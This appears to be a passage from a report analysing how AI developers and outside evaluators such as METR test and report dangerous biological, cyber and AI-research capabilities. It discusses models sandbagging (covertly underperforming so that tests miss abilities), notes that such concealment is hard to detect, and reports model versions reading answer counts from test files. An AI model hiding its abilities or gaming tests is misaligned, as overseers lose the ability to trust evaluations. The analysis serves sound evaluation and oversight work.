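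Comparing several estimates is more promising because it doesn't require waiting for a disaster. AI has no equivalent of the syndicated loan, but several outside teams could test Tern and compare their scores with Alder's. Asking Alder to test a rival's model would be less informative. A high score for that model would put no burden on Alder, so Alder might elicit everything the model could do and still test Tern less thoroughly.

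A floor would be harder to copy, because AI has no standard risk formula to base it on. A regulator could require safeguards for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever the developer's tests showed. This rule would burden developers of some harmless models, as the output floor burdens some safe banks, and it would miss a small model that was unusually good at one dangerous task.

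## Reports that a model lacks a dangerous biological or cyber capability

A developer's report that its model is harmless rests largely on tests that the model failed. Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than passing it is evidence that the model has the capability. Nobody can check such a report the way supervisors check a bank's risk estimates, by counting the days when losses exceeded them.

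### What a failed test proves

A single working attack on a protected computer proves that a model can write one, but even many failed attempts don't prove that it can't, because the test may be faulty or the testers may have put in too little effort.

Even a success needs careful interpretation, because the model may have done something easier than the testers intended. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra once failed to exploit the software flaw the testers had supplied. It then remembered a different flaw, already public, and used it to run its own code. This shows that Astra can exploit flaws it remembers, which is a narrower skill than the one OpenAI wanted to measure.

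Failures are harder to interpret. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins, if any, would bind to a target. Each set contained exactly one that would, but OpenAI did not tell the model that. Astra scored 0 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking one protein at random from each set would have scored about 20 percent, so Astra's score probably reflects how it handled not knowing the number of right answers more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some unfinished versions of the model had worked out the number from a label in the test's files.

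*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a formal version of this asymmetry for a model's claims about itself. A model's behaviour can refute a false claim to have an ability, but not a false claim to lack one. For example, a model might be shown two photographs of cell cultures, one healthy and one faintly contaminated. If it falsely claims that it can tell them apart, it has to give the same answer to both, and a tester who knows which is which will catch it once she has shown it both. A model that can tell them apart but denies it only has to ignore the difference. Its answers will then match those of a model that sees no difference, so no test based on answers can distinguish the two models.

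The proof assumes that the model has no memory between questions, and it treats any randomness in the answers as part of the question. It also covers only the ability to tell things apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. Within those limits, the proof implies that a developer has to assume its model was cooperating if it relies on test answers alone to conclude that the model lacks an ability.

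It is easier to refute a developer who understates a model's capabilities than a model that understates its own. If Alder reported that Tern could not diagnose failed experiments, an outsider with access to Tern could disprove this with a few good demonstrations, as long as Tern cooperated. But if the outsider failed to produce any, that would not prove Alder right, since both Alder and the outsider might have tested badly.

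### How a score comes out too low

The simplest way to under-elicit a model is to give it only one attempt. Suppose Tern succeeds at a task on 10 percent of independent attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will see it fail 90 percent of the time. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so a tester who allows ten attempts will see at least one success about 65 percent of the time. With 22 attempts, that chance rises to just over 90 percent.

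Real attempts are often not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task may misunderstand it every time. Suppose Tern tries 100 tasks once each and solves 10. If it had a 10 percent chance of solving each task, it would solve about 65 when given ten attempts at each. If it could always solve those 10 and never the other 90, it would still solve only 10. The developer has to run the extra attempts to find out which is true.

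How much the extra attempts matter also depends on the kind of harm. Someone breaking into a computer can often try many attacks until one works, while someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to learn whether a single attempt succeeded.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, collected examples of under-elicitation in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts, reasoning that a model that passes 10 percent of the time can probably be improved easily. By 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models one attempt at AI research tasks.

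Missing tools can matter even more. Meta concluded from low scores on some cyber tests that its model was not dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman thinks the model was harmless, so Meta's conclusion seems to have been correct even though its evidence did not support it.

Two teams can also get very different scores from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR got a score of 0.51 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic later got 0.21 from the same model and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. The difference between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so some of the difference between the teams may come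 from how each set up or scored the tasks.

Refusals also lower scores, as they did when Alder tested the release version of Tern. OpenAI therefore gives a second score for Astra that counts every refusal as correct. This is an upper limit on what the model would have scored if it had answered everything.

| Biology test | Questions | OpenAI's bar | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
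|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For the know-how test, the bar is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. For the other three, it is a score that only about the top fifth of experts reached.

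Whether Astra falls above or below the bar on the know-how test depends on how refusals are scored. Its scores correspond to about 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Marking the refusals wrong gives 63 percent, and marking them right gives 90 percent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra before release, leaves out the questions a model refuses, which would give about 86 percent here. Neither adjustment is ideal, because the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest.

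Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests largely avoids this problem. OpenAI did that on three newer tests of more advanced biology, and the scores were close to those of the ordinary version. Refusals therefore don't explain Astra's low scores on those tests.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies published results that often looked strong, then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

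In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models, including the new o3, were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, but had not yet crossed its threshold. On one of OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was losing its value. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of the threshold, or what results would have met it.

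Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities of this kind, citing open-ended testing and six multiple-choice tests. It compared the model's scores with those of older Gemini models but not with those of human experts. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the tests, and the differences on the other three could have been due to chance. The comparison is skewed in Gemini's favor on at least one test, because the experts took a harder version. Even so, a reader who saw only Google DeepMind's chart would not have known that the model was near expert level.

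Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that the weaker Sonnet 4 did not. It gave thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests determined its conclusions. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds "absurd". Anthropic also pointed out repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this is poor evidence that Sonnet 4 is safe, because Anthropic could not rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4.

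The companies may still have been right about all of these models. Someone who can answer questions about failed experiments can't necessarily coach a novice through months of laboratory work, and the companies had evidence they did not publish. Stein-Perlman also admits that he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation, so they don't show how common it was.

No company replied in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post. One reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds by arguing that current tests provide almost no evidence of real ability, since they don't require a model to remember things for long or to keep learning. If that is right, a high score is not alarming, but Anthropic would also have needed more than a low score to clear Sonnet 4. The same reader could not see why, on this view, Anthropic had treated Sonnet 4 as safe and the other model as dangerous.

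Stein-Perlman himself wrote in the comments that such tests might not really matter, because he did not expect the results to affect companies' decisions much. But in 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release when it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability.

### What the reports left out

For a more systematic comparison, Reed and colleagues checked the same three companies' reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. STREAM's criteria include whether a report states how many questions a test contains, which version of the model took it, and what results would rule a capability in or out. For most tests, two researchers scored the report separately, then settled disagreements with the third researcher. The team also sent its findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any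 objections.

At least one report fully met 8 of 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the remaining 7. The reporting on any single test usually met far fewer than these 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's highest count for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Three of the missing items matter especially for a claim that a model lacks a capability. No company printed an example question, so readers could not judge how closely a test resembled the danger. Anthropic, for example, described one private test only as 33 questions on biological weapons, which might have required anything from recalling facts to planning. No company fully described how it elicited the model's abilities, so readers could not tell how far a score might rise with more effort. None specified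 what evidence would have led it to conclude that the model had the capability.

Developers have some good reasons to withhold test questions and elicitation details. A published question might help an attacker or end up in the training data of later models, and elicitation details can be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed, and giving the full elicitation details to an outside party that can publicly vouch for them. These reasons don't explain why a company would not say what result would have changed its conclusion.

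The study covers only three reports, all published before STREAM. They were among the most detailed available, so the average report was probably worse. STREAM does not cover trials with human novices, and its scores measure how much a company disclosed, not how well it tested.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports from developers and outside evaluators on whether they gave the context a reader needs, such as who ran the tests, for how long, and with what access to the model. Only 7 specified the testers' access and resources. Only 3 gave any detail on how participants were chosen and paid or on their conflicts of interest, mostly for the people who supplied human scores for comparison rather than for the testers.

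None of the 20 reports stated when its results would go out of date. This matters more when a report concludes that a model lacks a capability than when it concludes that the model has one. If Tern has diagnosed a failed experiment, that result still holds next year, but if it couldn't, a new search tool or another round of training might change that.

The rules at the time gave developers little reason to disclose what access and resources the testers had. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two required or recommended doing so.

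### When everyone passes

A test can help rule out a capability only while models do badly on it. Once models score near the maximum, or far above any useful threshold, the test is saturated, and another high score provides almost no new information.

Saturation can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which had helped create the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. The easier format had probably reached its limit, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

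A developer can retire a saturated test, but it should also revisit the conclusions that depended on it. Stein-Perlman found a case in which Anthropic seems not to have done this, at least in public. Anthropic wrote when it released Sonnet 3.7 that it no longer considered one biology test able to rule out danger, but it used the test again when it released Claude 4, without repeating the warning.

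OpenAI's cyber tests have quickly stopped being informative. For Astra, the company retired two tests it had used to assess OpenAI's second-highest capability level. The replacements included ExploitBench, on which Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The newer version OpenAI then built from recent flaws was more informative, but it will stop being so once models master it too.

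Outside evaluators have the same problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model did too well for the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. When tests are too easy to show a model's limits, the conclusion depends more on judgement and on what the developer chooses to share.

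In biology, a top score on a test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Cyber testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated machine, so a success is close to the harmful act. But biology testers have to use questions and harmless experiments, and a model that answers every question correctly may still be unable to help a novice in the laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges this limit, saying that further laboratory trials might change its view of Astra.

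### Whether the reports of 2026 are better

The Astra card is a clear improvement on OpenAI's o3 report. For each biology test, it gives the number of questions or the dataset size, the threshold score, and how OpenAI chose that threshold. For several tests, it also describes the experts whose scores set the threshold. It warns that two of the tests may be saturated. It also includes results from SecureBio, which measured a score of 57.8 percent for Astra on the virology test, close to OpenAI's own result.

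Astra exceeded the bar on three of the four tests in the table, and OpenAI concluded that the model should "precautionarily" be treated as "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Readers still can't tell what OpenAI would have concluded if Astra had exceeded the bar on only two. OpenAI also describes its elicitation unevenly, listing the tools available in some tests but otherwise saying only that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods".

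Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, makes a similar distinction. Anthropic accepts that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It believes, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Admitting this doubt is more useful than stating flatly that a model is below the threshold, as companies tended to do in 2025.

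| Model and date | Evidence on biological capability | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | Matched or beat experts on three of four tests | Close to the threshold, but below it |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule the capability out | Treated as possibly present |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Weaker than Opus 4; thresholds mostly unexplained | Below the threshold |
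| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Beat experts on three of six tests, close on the rest | Below the threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Above the bar on three of four tests | Treated as present for known threats |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Below the bar on all four harder tests | Below the threshold for new threats |

The developers that assumed the capability was present did not need stronger evidence than the others. The published tests made about as strong a case against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Astra at the lower threshold. The companies differed mainly in where they put the burden of proof. OpenAI and Anthropic have increasingly asked whether they can show that a capability is absent, and have applied safeguards when they can't. OpenAI began preparing for this in June 2025, two months after the o3 report, when it set out plans for stronger biology safeguards and more testing.

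Assuming that a model has crossed a capability threshold removes the developer's incentive to test weakly at that threshold, much as the output floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement with an optimistic risk model. But Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's cyber filters to block some harmless work, and a developer that applied the strictest safeguards to every model would block such work even where there was no danger.

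Developers still claim that a capability is absent, but now at a higher threshold, where the tests are newer and the bars are less certain. OpenAI's four harder tests ask Astra to predict the results of biological experiments, most of them unpublished. OpenAI says it had difficulty setting a bar for three of the tests and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The closest result was still well short of its bar, at 0.528 against 0.600, but OpenAI calls its bars preliminary and expects to change some of them. Readers also have to trust that OpenAI set the bars before it saw the results.

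Developers also still rely on comparisons with other models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 emphasised that the model did not advance the company's frontier beyond its more capable models. This is good evidence that Sonnet 5 adds no new danger if Anthropic assessed those models correctly and gave Sonnet 5 matching safeguards. If Anthropic underestimated those models' capabilities, it will have underestimated Sonnet 5's for the same reason.

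Developers also treat saturated tests inconsistently. OpenAI counted two possibly saturated biology tests as reasons for caution. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. That may be fair, since using simulated people is a real weakness in a test of persuasion. But if a high score on a saturated test is inconclusive, the developer still has to decide what to assume until it has a better test.

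### When the model may be holding back

A report that a model lacks a capability assumes that the model does its best once testers have given it enough attempts, tools and freedom to answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that investigators could not reliably tell which models were concealing their abilities. OpenAI similarly wrote that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. This is not evidence that Astra has done so.

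Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in use inside the company found no sandbagging. That is mildly reassuring, but the monitoring may have missed sandbagging, just as a failed capability test may have missed a real ability. Looking for suspiciously low scores would not solve the problem, since a weak model also gets low scores. Mahran shows that if a strong model imitates a weaker one perfectly, no evaluator who sees only its behaviour can tell them apart. Evidence that the model does not control, such as readings of its internal workings, might help, but finding nothing there would not prove that the ability was absent.

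## Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research

Readers of the biology and cyber reports could criticise a developer's published reasoning but could not compare it with the company's private writing. METR was able to make that comparison for Anthropic's February and August 2026 assessments of its models' ability to speed up AI research. Both times, METR saw unpublished evidence and published its disagreements. This is the best-documented case so far of an outsider checking what a developer says its models can do.

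### Why faster research is a danger

In its February risk report, Anthropic explained why it worries about models that can do research. A sudden jump in technology could upset the balance of power within and between countries, even if people stayed in control of the models. Models with dangerous goals might also cause a catastrophe themselves. Anthropic pays most attention to AI research because rapid progress there could create many further risks.

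The speedup could also compound. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build each generation of models. If AI help doubles its speed once, every later generation takes 6 months. If each generation doubles the speed again, the next ones take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, and infinitely many would fit into one year. Real research would hit limits long before that, such as the time it takes to train a model, but Anthropic takes a version of this seriously. In the company's most acute scenario, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, a year of progress is equivalent to scaling AI up by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion.

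Alder could reduce the danger from Tern by delaying its release. A delay would not reduce the danger from a model that speeds up research, because the speedup happens inside the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has a model that appears more powerful than its best public one and does not plan to release it. Anthropic's staff can still use that model to build the next one.

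### From full automation to a doubling

In February, Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could fully automate the work needed for research in key fields. By August, it had updated the threshold to whether automating AI research had doubled the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI began to help. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as calling this a "potential early warning" rather than evidence that the danger has arrived.

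A factor of two is less open to interpretation than "significantly help", the wording in Alder's framework. But test scores don't measure how fast progress is now, how fast it was before AI helped, or how much of the difference AI caused, so Anthropic still has to estimate all three.

Mowshowitz suspects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer would change the threshold. In this case, though, the change seems to have lowered the threshold, since research could double in speed well before AI could do all of it.

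### Sixteen answers in February

By February, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey, whose most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45 percent. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 45 percent, the survey would have recorded no warnings.

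Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would have been more accurate to say that one person had not answered and that the other 15 had put the chance below 50 percent, some only after the follow-up.

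Checking only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose 3 of 16 people think a model meets the threshold, but one of them misreads the question and chooses the lowest answer. Two of the other 13 also misread it and say the model meets the threshold, so the first count is 4. If the company goes back to those 4 people, the two who answered too high correct their answers, and the count falls to 2. The correct count is 3, but nobody contacts the person who answered too low.

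METR thought staff might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

| Flaw | METR's grade | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer covered everything below 50% | Significant | Weak testing |
| Staff may be poor judges of AI's effect on their work | Significant | Weak testing |
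| Anthropic ruled out only full automation, not a large speed-up before it | Significant | Weak testing |
| Anthropic did not argue that AI research would be automated before other dangerous research | Significant | Weak testing |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Honest error or favourable interpretation |
| Anthropic questioned only the alarming answers again | Minor | Weak testing |
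| The survey's title and headings hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Weak testing |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Weak testing |
| The public report left out the word "modest" | Minor | Honest error or favourable interpretation |

METR graded each flaw by how much it weakened the argument. A "significant" flaw introduced real doubt without overturning the conclusion. METR removed its points about the missing answer and the missing word from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct both.

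The survey gave staff a fairly strong hint about the expected answer, because the key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Staff also knew that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level.

METR graded the small sample as a minor problem, but the sample size would have mattered even if every answer had been reassuring. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model met the threshold, there would still have been a nearly one in five chance that a random sample of 16 included none of them.

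The focus on full automation was probably a more serious mistake than any in the survey. METR imagined AI systems that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Progress could then speed up enormously without full automation. Barnett and Thiergart's point about proxies applies here, because an AI system's failure to fully automate research is reassuring only if the danger requires full automation.

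METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. This included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any credible account, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately given METR supporting evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes, though METR did not think this was enough by itself. In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

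So Anthropic's conclusion was right, but its report gave readers little reason to believe it. The same survey might well have been just as reassuring about a more dangerous model. By the time METR finished its review on April 27, Anthropic also had a considerably more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report's argument nor the review covered.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

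By August, Anthropic had built a test called CoBench, which provides better evidence than a survey. A model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. According to Mowshowitz, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

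Anthropic also tracked its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on this index, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The two measures gave quite different impressions of Model 2, perhaps because it is specialised for research, as Mowshowitz suspects, or because one of the measures is poor.

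Anthropic publicly concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in February, and said it was less confident than before.

The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

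METR's objection is reasonable, because nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Suppose such estimates typically miss by about 0.3 in either direction. An estimate of 1.97 would then leave a 46 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic believed it had probably overestimated, which would lower that chance, but it still called a speed-up above 2 plausible. Alder would have misled readers in the same way if it had said only that Tern scored below the experts.

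The August statement fits *selective disclosure*, since Anthropic knew how close its estimate was to the threshold and left this out of the public version. It also meets the definition of underreporting, because Anthropic expressed more confidence in public that it was below the threshold than its own analysis supported. The understatement was small, but it concerned whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold it had set itself.

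### What METR found in November

METR's reviewers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw results for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

METR judged that the models Anthropic had on July 15, the last day the August report covered, had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold, though the catastrophic risk from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe this as its official view, went further and said that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

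METR's main public measurement compares how fast Anthropic's index rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR made different assumptions about the benchmarks, such as how their difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

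The estimate is a ratio, so it also depends on the earlier rate. If an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier rate was really 12 points, the figure falls to about 1.6. This may have affected METR's result. When METR included models from all developers, it got a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Its possible explanations included that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been understated and that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

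Most of the METR team judged from all the evidence, not just the index, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so it is less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

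| When | Who | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in public | Less than 2 |
| August | Anthropic, in private | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| Published in November | METR, from one indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
| Late September | Anthropic, with the release of Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Autumn | Anthropic, with the release of a Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| November | METR, from the index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

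The figures in the table may not all measure the same thing, so they don't show that the speed-up dipped in September and then rose. "At least 1.5" is a minimum, which a company can state truthfully while believing the real figure is much higher. Part of the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding recent unreleased models, which outsiders could not have included.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

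Anthropic's threshold concerns the part of the speed-up that comes from automation. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase, but it was very unsure of this number, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

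If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold. At that share, the total speed-up would have to reach 2.25 times for AI alone to account for a doubling. But Anthropic's threshold is measured from the pace before AI helped at all, while METR's comparison starts in March 2024. If AI had already made research 20 percent faster in METR's earlier period, its total effect would be slightly more than a doubling by the same calculation. The published figures, even if all correct, are therefore not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

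Staff gave much higher estimates for their own work. When they answered informal Slack polls in October by clicking on emoji, their average estimate was that Anthropic's strongest internal model let them work roughly 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In its review of the February report, it had already doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, based on its experience running randomised trials with programmers.

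Even if the staff were right that they work 12 times faster, research would not be 12 times faster. Suppose half of a project's time is staff work and the other half is waiting for training runs. Making the staff 12 times faster would make the whole project only about 1.8 times faster, and no increase in their speed could make it more than twice as fast.

The same problem affects counts of code. In June, Anthropic said that its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that faster coding has limited benefit if other work is a strict bottleneck. Engineers may also use faster coding to try ideas that they would once have skipped, some of which will lead nowhere. One researcher told METR that this was happening, because each idea used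 to take a day or two to implement.

### The evidence that stayed private

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so METR could say which of its conclusions depended on redacted material but could not show that material. The redacted evidence included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this finding on trust because they can't see the analysis behind it.

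Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but, according to Brinsa, argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

This reason has some merit, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a guide to it would add to the danger. But withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more. The reason will also get stronger as the danger grows, because the best evidence of a large speed-up is often a description of what caused it. If developers followed this rule, the public would learn least about those whose research was speeding up most.

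Publishing the full data might not have ended the argument, but it would have let other people try to interpret the evidence. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure what to conclude from it.

### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic's policy applies the threshold if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models.

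Anthropic could therefore accept the duties that come with the threshold without conceding that it had been wrong in August. It may simply have been cautious. A company that waits for proof of a doubling will learn of it only afterward, so it makes sense to base an early warning on a forecast. But the statement doesn't answer METR's question about the July models. If those models had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic acknowledged it about four months late.

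### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. FutureSearch reports that the company's published documentation for Argon lists both of its AI research thresholds as not reached.

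By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on November 29, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of models newer than the ones in the October report. AI could also contribute a great deal to each new model without making progress faster than before, if the remaining problems were getting harder. In that case the index would keep rising steadily, but its rise would have slowed without AI. This counts as a speed-up if Google DeepMind compares its progress with what would have happened without AI, but not if it compares its progress with the past.

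The contrast resembles what German banks did when they reported some loans as safer but charged more interest on them. But a bank loses customers if it charges too much, so its interest rates are good evidence of what it believes. An executive who talks up his company's progress in an interview risks much less, and may have been exaggerating. To tell which account is more accurate, an outsider would need the index and the records of how staff used AI.

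### Did Anthropic mean to understate?

Anthropic had a reason to prefer a figure below two. Its policy lists work it plans to finish by the time its models reach the threshold, including ambitious security research and a complete log of critical AI development, which AI systems would check for problems. Mowshowitz judged in August that the company was not close to finishing all of it. Once its models cross the threshold, Anthropic must also get a full external review if a report has significant redactions.

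Most of the flaws that METR found in the February report tended to make the model look less capable. These were the survey's lowest answer, its headings, the follow-up messages and the miscounted reply. Plosser and Santos took a similar pattern among banks as evidence against mere incompetence, but the pattern is weaker evidence here. METR was looking for weaknesses in an argument that risk was low, so it was bound to find mostly mistakes that made the risk look lower.

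There are also innocent explanations for the individual flaws. Anthropic's tests had stopped being useful, and a survey was a quick replacement. People who write a survey to confirm that a model is below a threshold can easily phrase it badly without noticing. Some of the five staff may have misunderstood the question, as Anthropic said. In August, the company's central estimate was below two, and it believed the true figure was probably lower, so its public statement matched its best guess. It may have left out the details for the same reason it redacted METR's evidence in November.

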